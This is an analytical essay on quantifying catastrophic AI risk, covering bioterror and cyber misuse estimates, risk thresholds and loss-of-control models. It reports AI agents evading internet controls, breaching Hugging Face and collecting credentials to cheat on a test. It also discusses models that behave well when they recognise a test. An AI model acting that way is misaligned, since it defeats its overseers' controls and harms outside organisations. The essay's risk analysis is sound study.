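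Their main argument for having risk thresholds at all is that these limits directly concern harm to society, whereas an ability may turn out to be harmless. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. The company remains free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a regulator might prevent this by prescribing particular measures.

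But a company that cannot change the limit has a reason to lower its estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies assign each step of an attack to a different assessor so that no assessor can manipulate the total. Splitting the steps between assessors would worsen the problem Murray and colleagues identified, that each expert has a different attack in mind.

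A company can also make a risk look smaller by dividing it up. If a regulator allows each type of attack a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, a company that splits one type into five raises its total allowance fivefold. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast, each set at 30 in a million. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is close to the sum of the three.

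The choice of baseline causes a similar difficulty. For dangers that already exist, such as cyber attacks, it makes sense to limit how much a new AI model increases the risk. But if each company measures that increase against a world that already contains its competitors' models, each can report a small increase while the total risk keeps rising. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are better placed than companies to settle such questions, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies.

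In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal into a method for setting common minimum thresholds. They measure misuse risk by expected harm, multiplied by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for one that only approved users can reach, and possibly higher for one whose weights anyone can download. Two equally capable models can therefore need different thresholds. They provide an illustrative calculation for cyber attacks, but find the evidence on biological attacks too thin to produce a figure. For AI that automates AI research, they abandon expected harm and base the threshold on how fast AI is improving.

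### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Advocates of risk thresholds for AI often cite aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the standard in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for large aircraft. A failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

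The figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that aircraft had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of these. They concluded that catastrophic system failures should occur less than once in 10 million hours. Checking whether all the possible failures together met that target would have been impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 kinds and gave each an equal share:

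(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The famous figure is therefore a limit for each *kind* of catastrophic failure. Murray and colleagues convert it into one catastrophic event every 114,155 aircraft years, which is correct for a single kind of failure in an aircraft that flies continuously. If an aircraft had 100 such kinds, all at the limit, there would be one catastrophic event about every 1,142 aircraft years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could then have a catastrophe every three years or so. The FAA says its figures are not targets for the accident rate, and that aircraft have proved acceptably safe under the whole set of rules.

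Those rules include a good deal of conditional analysis. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the result would not be catastrophic. A manufacturer generally cannot avoid this requirement by calculating that the part almost never fails. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

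The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the regulation behind the new guidance, adds a similar check for hidden faults, which nobody notices until something else breaks. For certain pairs of failures, engineers assume that the hidden one has already happened and show that the chance of the other is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The pair must still meet the one-in-a-billion limit, but the extra check gives the aircraft some protection if engineers have badly underestimated the chance of the hidden fault. A developer could apply the same check to an AI model by assuming that its refusal training has failed and estimating how likely the remaining safeguards are to stop an attack.

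The probability figure itself is much harder to transfer to AI, because an AI model has no parts with known failure rates. Attackers also look for the weakest defence, whereas mechanical failures are not deliberate. The FAA restricts its probability figures to "statistically controllable" hazards, and attacks on an AI model hardly fit that description.

Aviation offers a precedent for such cases. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability rules because evacuations vary too much to calculate the chance that a failure will matter. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability tests. An AI regulator that can't calculate the probability of the worst attacks could likewise require specific safeguards against them and test how well those safeguards work. It could reserve numerical limits for dangers with enough past data to support them.

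## Misuse: biological and cyber attacks

Criminals attack computer networks every day, so analysts can check some estimates of cyber misuse against police reports, insurance claims and tests on simulated networks. They have almost no such record for biological misuse. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, and no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic. Analysts therefore have to estimate the probability of an epidemic started by terrorists from other kinds of evidence.

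### Lone attackers and epidemics

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for people who act alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His model multiplies six quantities:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

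A is the number of people with the education and money to try. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, such as checks on orders and the police. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then estimates how the risk of an epidemic would change if AI crossed two thresholds. AI would cross the first if a randomised trial showed that it raised the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. It would cross the second if it helped such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rated satisfactory. He estimates that if AI crossed both and nobody added safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15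 per cent to about 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90 per cent interval for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000.

The table shows his central estimates, first without AI and then with AI past both thresholds. The last row multiplies the others.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
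| People able to try (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Get past practical obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Successful releases per year | 0.0059, then 0.0117 | 0.0016, then 0.0343 | 0.0005, then 0.0104 |

Trained biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, but with AI the much larger group of graduates accounts for about 60 per cent. O stays the same even though AI has crossed the planning threshold, because Righetti assumes that the lower ability of the extra people who reach this stage roughly cancels the benefit of better plans.

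### Checking the arithmetic

Righetti's summary table misleadingly describes O as the share of attackers who "would still be caught or stopped", but a more detailed table gives almost the same figures as success rates. Using the summary table's definition gives 2.4 per cent a year for the AI scenario, more than twice what he reports. If O is instead the success rate, the model gives 0.0079 successful releases a year without AI and 0.0564 with it. He assumes that one release in five would start an epidemic, so the annual probabilities are 0.16 and 1.1 per cent, close to the reported ones.

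The death tolls don't match either. An epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people on average, and 0.15 per cent of that is 3,750, not 2,000. Righetti's 2,000 is the median of his simulations, which gives little weight to the rare runs with enormous death tolls, whereas calculating expected harm requires the mean. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the long-tailed shape he uses for most of his inputs, his intervals imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. The headline figures would then be roughly four times too low for a cost-benefit calculation.

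Another problem has the opposite effect and raises the estimated risk. The main model assumes that one science graduate in 33 million would try to cause an epidemic in any given year. An appendix puts the rate for an ordinary person at one in a billion, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion, so the main figure is above that range. An error may explain part of the gap. Righetti compares would-be attackers with people who plot to kill American presidents. There have been 32 known plots since the Second World War among roughly 175 million adults, which is about one per 400 million people per year, but the main text gives 32 per 400 million.

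The choice of rate greatly affects the estimate. If the biologists' rate stays the same and everyone else's falls to one in a billion, doubling with AI as before, the annual probability of an epidemic rises only from 0.12 to 0.28 per cent. The doubling is also a guess, based on Righetti's plausible reasoning that more people would attempt an attack if AI made it easier. This assumption accounts for almost half of the increase in his main estimate, and no test of an AI model could confirm it. He says the share of people who would try is among the hardest inputs to estimate, partly because the police may not publicise foiled plots.

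Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own figures. Their median probability rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, and their median death toll from 2,000 to 8,000. These figures support the model less than they seem to, because the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first. Some reviewers' 90 per cent intervals did not overlap with one another.

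Righetti also considers a third threshold, at which AI helps identify new viruses capable of causing a pandemic. The median death toll then rises to about 52,000 a year, mainly because he assumes each epidemic would be deadlier.

### What 46 experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study published in July 2025, in which the Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The general forecasters gave similar answers.

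The survey's figures look close to Righetti's, but they are for an event with a death toll ten times as high and a cause not limited to lone attackers. The two sources are also not independent, because Righetti used the survey to help set several of his inputs and recruited his five superforecasters from its participants.

AI had already passed the virology test by the time the survey's results came out. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. The experts' estimate may not be 1.5 per cent now, because those who thought the test was years out of reach may have pictured a far more capable AI model passing it. Only a new survey could show whether seeing a model from early 2025 pass has persuaded them that the danger has grown or that the test is a poorer sign of danger than they had believed.

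The experts' median estimate was 1.25 per cent a year in a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept the most capable models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their refusals, and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

That is a fall of 0.85 percentage points. Even if every such epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the safeguards would save an expected 850 lives a year. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti takes from American government guidance, they would be worth $7.4 billion a year. This estimate depends on models being closed. If Casper is right that open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, the developers' half of the package would protect for about that long, and screening DNA orders would then have to provide most of the protection.

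### Nine models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the six-step method described earlier to nine kinds of cyber attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to operations by well-resourced states. It divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or running malicious code.

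In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in late 2025 increased the expected annual loss. An AI able to solve every task in the study's two benchmarks would increase it much further. AI mainly helped unskilled attackers in some scenarios and skilled ones in others, with no general rule about who benefits most. It could increase the loss by raising the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate or the damage. A defender who prepared only for more unskilled attackers would therefore miss part of the risk.

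The evidence behind these results is uneven. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert per round, for ten parameters at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human specialist looked over the answers.

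In the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The simulated experts also sometimes said that an AI model able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, although they had been told that it could solve all the easier tasks too. The human experts made odd mistakes as well. One estimated that a parameter with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

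If the simulated experts are as cautious about the other eight scenarios, those models understate the danger. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Comparisons within and between models are more useful. For example, AI seems to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage, so a company could prioritise defences at those points.

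The models are also going out of date quickly. In October 2025 the best AI model solved 55 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. By July 2026 the figure was about 93 per cent, according to Anterola and colleagues, who dropped the benchmark because it could no longer distinguish between the strongest AI models.

### A threshold for cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues base their common minimum threshold for cyber attacks on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their evidence of what AI can do comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No AI model released before 2026 had completed it. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six.

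They calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in losses. Nearly three-quarters of that, $49.7 billion, comes from unskilled, high-volume crime such as phishing. They leave out any help that AI gives to defenders, who are probably strongest against this kind of crime. But even if defenders prevented all $49.7 billion of those losses, about $18 billion would remain.

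For comparison, they use a limit of $1 billion a year. Even if the true cost of cybercrime is $100 billion, the bottom of their range, public access would add about $14 billion in losses, which is well over the limit. To meet it, a developer would have to restrict access enough to cut the added harm to 1.5 per cent of what public access would cause. Nobody has shown that screening customers achieves this.

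The billion-dollar limit is open to question. It comes from laws in California and New York that use it as the damage threshold for catastrophic harm, and California's law applies it to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues apply it to a year's total damage, most of it from small crimes. A model would therefore fail if it raised global cybercrime by 0.2 per cent, a change too small to detect. They acknowledge the mismatch, and that most of the other inputs are their own assumptions.

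Their proposed threshold avoids the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the whole simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget. They fix the budget because models succeed more often with more computing time, so a developer could make a dangerous model look safe by testing it with a small budget.

They also require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, so that the decision does not depend on one lucky attempt. With the interval they chose, however, a single success in any number of attempts is enough to meet that condition. Chance can also favour the developer, since a model that completes the attack 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. More attempts would make it less likely that the test misses such a model, and requiring two or three completions would make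 it less likely that luck alone meets the condition.

Despite these faults, this is the paper's most usable result, because outsiders can repeat the test and see whether a model passes. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both crossed the threshold before the proposal was published.

### Why biology did not get one

The same method produced no figure for biological attacks. Analysts can observe, at least roughly, how often cyber crime attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much they cost, but they can observe none of these for sophisticated biological attacks. Experts can still estimate each stage, but Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody can check those estimates against real cases, because no such attack has happened.

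Tests of AI models also focus on the wrong stage of an attack. They mostly measure knowledge of biology, where AI already does very well, whereas physical work and hands-on skill are harder to test. An attacker has to succeed at every stage. If AI raised the chance of finding the right information from 50 per cent to 100 per cent and the other stages stayed the same, the chance of completing the attack would only double. Progress in laboratory automation could make the other stages easier, so this limit may not last.

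Trials that cover most of the route have given unclear results. Anthropic measured how much its models helped people write detailed laboratory plans. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance, and a model that recognised the test might have held back.

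Righetti did publish a number based on much the same evidence. The two papers have different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. A common threshold needs a figure precise enough to hold a company to, and nobody has one. Someone deciding whether to buy a safeguard can use a much rougher estimate. Righetti values the added harm in his AI scenario at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, a safeguard that costs $100 million a year would be worth buying if it prevented just over 1 per cent of the harm, so his estimate would have to be far too high to change the decision.

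### Attackers who change their plans

Attackers can respond to a new safeguard by looking for another way to cause harm, but all these calculations give their behaviour a fixed probability, like the failure of a pump.

Suppose criminals attack hospitals six times a year and water companies four times (all figures here are invented). Each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack costs a hospital $20 million and a water company $10 million. The government then pays for defences that cut the chance of success against hospitals to 2 per cent.

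| | Before | After, if the criminals carry on as usual | After, if they all switch to water companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on hospitals | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Attempts on water companies | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Expected loss per year | $16 million | $6.4 million | $10 million |

An analyst who held the number of attempts fixed would estimate that the defences save $9.6 million a year, when they actually save $6 million. The defences could even increase total losses, because criminals care about the ransom, not the public's losses. If an attack on a water company did $30 million of damage to the public, the switch would raise total losses from $24 million to $30 million.

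This objection is older than the debate about AI. In 2008, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, which assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices. The committee advised the department not to use the assessment in its existing form. One of its main complaints was that terrorists are intelligent adversaries who observe defences and choose their attacks accordingly.

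The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a similar criticism of a formula American officials used that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence to calculate risk. The three are not independent, because an attacker is more likely to threaten a target that is vulnerable and valuable. He and Gerald Brown later argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that attackers know things the analyst does not, including their own plans, and may react to what the analyst does. If a government publishes a low probability for one kind of attack and moves its guards elsewhere, that attack becomes more attractive.

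Supporters of PRA accept that attackers adapt but think the method still works. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), by Barry Ezell and colleagues, defends event trees as one tool among several, which analysts can combine with models of how an attacker decides. In the example above, the analyst would predict the switch by assuming that criminals go wherever they expect to earn most. This works fairly well for criminals who want money. Predicting what someone who wants to start an epidemic would do is much harder, because researchers know so little about who such people are or what would deter them.

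Righetti includes a simple version of this by assuming that a larger share of people would try as the task becomes easier. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute may also have allowed for adaptation in their overall estimates, for instance by expecting attackers to move to open-weight models, but readers cannot tell how many did.

Another response is to choose safeguards that are hard to avoid. If only one DNA company screens its orders, an attacker can buy from a competitor. A law that requires every company to screen prevents this, at least within one country. Idaho National Laboratory's method assumes that the attacker gets in, so engineers who use it do not have to predict the entry point, but they still have to decide which machines the attacker would most like to destroy.

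### Likelier attacks or worse ones

In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense in September 2026, Ryan Brobst of the Washington think tank FDD argues that AI companies have their priorities wrong. He agrees that they should stop people from using AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and he sees far less effort to keep AI from making those attacks deadlier.

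Brobst thinks that what terrorists know strongly affects how many people they kill. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people and the Boston Marathon bombing only a few, a difference he attributes largely to better information and planning in Oklahoma City, both of which AI can supply. He also cites a bombing in Las Vegas in January 2025, which police described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device, and a guide to AI tools that the Islamic State has circulated among its supporters.

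Righetti argues for starting with the worst events. Natural epidemics kill about 300,000 people on average, by one estimate he cites, so adding half a percentage point to the yearly chance of one that size would add 1,500 expected deaths a year. He doubts that smaller biological attacks could match this, because there would have to be more than ten a year that each killed over 100 people, and he expects governments to respond after the first few. His point about government responses is strong, and it also applies to bombings, since a government can learn from one before the next. An epidemic may kill millions before anyone can correct the mistake that allowed it.

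The estimates in this section roughly indicate how much conventional violence AI would have to cause to deserve the same priority as epidemics. Righetti's main estimate is that AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year through epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies at least 1,200, because the estimated probability rose by 1.2 percentage points and each epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people. To match these figures, AI would have to cause between 12 and 120 extra attacks a year with 100 deaths each. Brobst describes nothing close to that so far. His evidence is much firmer, though, because AI has already helped people plan conventional attacks, while the epidemic estimates rest only on models and surveys.

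His argument is more convincing as a claim about what companies should do next. Repeated safeguards decline in value, as the previous section described, so a company that already has several against biological misuse may gain little from another. If it has done little to prevent conventional attacks, its first few measures there could save more lives for the same money, even though conventional attacks pose less total danger.

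The two views lead to different safeguards. Someone who puts severity first would remove hazardous biology from training data, block dangerous questions, limit advanced biological features to approved users and require DNA companies to screen orders. She would also pay for vaccines and disease surveillance in case prevention fails. Righetti favours targeted measures of this kind and compares them to making seat belts compulsory instead of banning cars. Such measures place a fairly small burden on society because few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses.

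Brobst wants companies to hire specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons, and to review the probability of threats as well as their magnitude. He also wants AI models to refuse to translate weapons manuals or design replacement parts, and companies to work with the police and intelligence agencies to find suspicious accounts, even when no single conversation breaks the rules. The refusals seem the weakest of these ideas, because millions of people use AI to translate technical documents and design parts for harmless reasons, and a militant whose request is refused can try an open-weight model or ask a bilingual friend.

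Finding suspicious accounts could help against both rare and common attacks, but it works better against common ones. If a company with 100 million users flagged one in every 10,000 innocent users, it would report about 10,000 innocent people to the police. At the rate Righetti assumes for science graduates, only three of its users would be trying to start an epidemic in a given year. More people probably plan shootings or bombings, so each report of such a plan would be more likely to concern a real plot.

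The same choice comes up in cyber crime. Anterola and colleagues calculate that unskilled crime accounts for most of the losses that AI would add, so a government that considered only expected harm might start with phishing and fraud. One that put severity first would protect power grids and hospitals, where a single attack could kill people. The government has less need to choose here, because some defences serve both aims. Offline backups, for instance, limit the damage from both a teenager's ransomware and an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

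## Loss of control: a risk without a track record

Terrorists have tried to spread diseases, and natural epidemics show how many people a pathogen can kill. By contrast, no AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, and nothing in nature closely resembles such an event. An analyst doing PRA therefore has no past frequency to start from. An analyst who assumes the event happens also has little to work from, because there is no record of how the harm would spread or where it would stop.

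Researchers have not agreed on the steps that would lead to loss of control either. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, listed six. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives a similar but not identical list, which includes, for example, a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

An AI system might also react to the safeguards against it. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would try to defeat attempts to stop it. Human attackers adapt too, as the previous section described, but here the possible opponent is the same system that developers test, which makes the test results less informative.

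To take invented figures, suppose that one AI system in five has dangerous goals, that a test catches nine in ten of these, and that safe systems always pass. A system that passes then has about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous systems can recognise the test and behave well during it, it might catch only one in ten. A system that passes would then have an 18 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 20 per cent before the test, so the developer would have learned almost nothing.

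This also complicates conditional severity analysis. In the hospital example, the analyst could assume that one backup survived and work out the consequences. With loss of control, whether a defence survives may depend on how the AI system responds to it, and that system may be more capable than any she has seen.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The report remains a useful historical model because Carlsmith estimated the chance that each step of his argument would be true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones were.

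| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
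| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

These figures can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because each probability already assumes the earlier steps. But the total is sensitive to changes in the figures. Carlsmith's low-end and high-end figures gave totals from about 0.1 per cent to about 40 per cent. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15 per cent, for instance from 40 to 46 per cent, doubles the total. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

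Open Philanthropy also asked other researchers for estimates. The median was about 9 per cent, but the estimates varied widely, and a few reviewers gave no overall probability because they were reluctant to accept his division into steps.

The first two steps were forecasts in 2021 and are much less speculative now. AI companies compete to build agents that plan and act, and some of those agents have broken into other companies' computers. An analyst who treats both steps as certain and changes nothing else gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9 per cent. That is nearly twice the original estimate, although she has learned nothing new about whether such systems would seek power or whether people could stop them.

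### The objection to long chains

Some critics think that an argument with many steps produces too low a probability, almost regardless of its subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith accepts that this problem is real and describes three ways it can arise.

People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If someone never goes above 90 per cent, she will give an event that is certain to happen at most 53 per cent when she divides it into six steps, and at most 35 per cent with ten. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. Someone estimating step 5 has to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and earlier warnings did not prevent it. If she pictures today's world instead, her estimate will probably be too low.

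Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a step is false. Developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release them by accident. Carlsmith therefore treats his total as a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for the scenarios he left out.

He replies that a short argument has the opposite fault. Someone who estimates the conclusion directly can easily overlook how many things have to go wrong first, and some events do require many conditions. Bias in one method is not enough to show that another is better.

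He also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. These multiply to 4.6 per cent, slightly below the six-step total. If the objection were right, the total would be higher. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he already had the longer version in mind and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. A better test would give each version to a different group of people who had seen neither.

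Carlsmith also had doubts in the other direction. Specific visions of the future tend to be wrong, often for reasons that nobody discussed at the time, and most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already worried about it. The objection to long chains is therefore a good reason to distrust 5 per cent as a precise figure, but it doesn't show that the true risk is higher. The chain is more useful for locating a disagreement, because two people who differ about the total can find out whether they disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems or about how well the world would respond to failures.

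### A narrow interval from uncertain inputs

A simulation from June 2026 instead uses a bow-tie diagram, which joins a fault tree to an event tree. At its centre is loss of control over advanced AI by 2070. The left side shows six threats, such as AI systems that deceive their developers or accumulate resources, each with two or three preventive safeguards. The right side shows six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, each with its own mitigating safeguards.

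The analysts multiplied each threat's probability by the chance that all its safeguards fail. For deceptive systems, the central figures are 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45, or 2.7 per cent. They added the results for the six threats and, after 1,000 runs with varying inputs, reported a median total of 12.8 per cent and a 90 per cent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 per cent.

That is very precise for an event that has never happened, and most of the precision comes from assuming that the inputs are independent. In each run, the computer drew every input separately, so figures that were too high were usually offset by others that were too low. But an analyst who is too optimistic about one safeguard is probably too optimistic about the rest. The table shows the results that the published inputs give under other assumptions.

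| How the inputs vary | Chance of loss of control by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Independently, as in the simulation | 11.3 to 14.4% |
| All too high or all too low together | About 6 to 23% |
| All at the lowest or highest values allowed | About 4 to 30% |

The analysts' own sensitivity test also supports this. When they changed only the starting probabilities of the threats, the result ranged from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent, well outside the interval.

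They also assumed that the safeguards against each threat fail independently. This is particularly doubtful when the cause may react to the safeguards, because an AI system that can defeat one is more likely to defeat the next. In the extreme case, where a threat that gets past its strongest safeguard gets past all of them, the same inputs add up to about 38 per cent.

The inputs are themselves uncertain. The analysts found no direct figures for many of them, so they inferred values from general remarks in other publications, including Carlsmith's report. They note that their result agrees with expert estimates, but this agreement is weak support when the inputs come from the same experts.

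The analysts report an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 *if* control is lost, and conclude that mitigation works in most scenarios. The severity figure looks wrong, because under their stated formula it already includes the roughly one-in-eight chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 10 because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together. The conclusion that mitigation works in most scenarios therefore does not follow.

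The simulation may still help to rank safeguards. Techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend changed the total most, by about 10 per cent in either direction, while controls on who can use advanced AI changed it by about 4 per cent. Even this ranking depends partly on the diagram, where the first safeguard acts against three threats and the second against one.

### Which outcome the probability is for

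The simulation estimates a 12.8 per cent chance of losing control, with consequences that range from repairable to fatal, whereas Carlsmith estimates a 5.1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe. The two figures therefore don't show that the risk has more than doubled. The event in Carlsmith's chain closest to loss of control is the trillion dollars of damage in step 4, which he put at 13.5 per cent.

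Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why analysts have to specify which endpoint they mean. They distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but can never regain real influence over their future.

Predictions of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment each need different evidence. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would survive, even though people live in very different places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Someone who predicts irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, and someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why people could not take back the decisions they had handed over. A country that has not recovered after 50 years has suffered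 terribly, but this does not prove that it will never recover.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate outcomes that follow a large disaster from outcomes that arrive without one. If C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once it has happened, then:

P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C)

Carlsmith's chain fits the first part of this formula if C is his trillion dollars of damage. P(C) is 13.5 per cent, and Q is 1 − 0.40 × 0.95, or 62 per cent, which again gives 5.1 per cent. His chain has no second part, because every route in it includes that damage. If a gradual handover of decisions had, say, a 3 per cent chance of leading to permanent disempowerment without any such disaster, the total would be 8.1 per cent, and an analyst who assumed a sudden crisis would miss the additional 3 percentage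 points.

### What the 2026 incidents add

Since April 2026, AI agents have broken into outside computer systems several times. The most serious known case is the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models were taking a difficult cybersecurity test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research network.

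The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and credentials that might help the group. Others recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to take part.

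Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their independence was limited. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted the investigation to one week of the agents' activity. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators also had to rely heavily on one of the models involved to search the records, and could not be sure they would notice if it lied to them.

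Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic, by contrast, traced their incidents to tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models mistook a real company for a fictional target, while another stopped when it recognised that its target was real. A model that makes such a mistake is dangerous, but it provides less evidence about loss of control than one that works around a restriction.

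An analyst who wants to use these events as precursors could split the probability of a catastrophe in two:

Catastrophes per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

The incidents are some evidence about the first quantity. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that in a UK AI Security Institute study, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 14 per cent, and it applies only to those tests. Test conditions also matter a great deal. OpenAI found that, in the kind of test that led to the breach, models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT.

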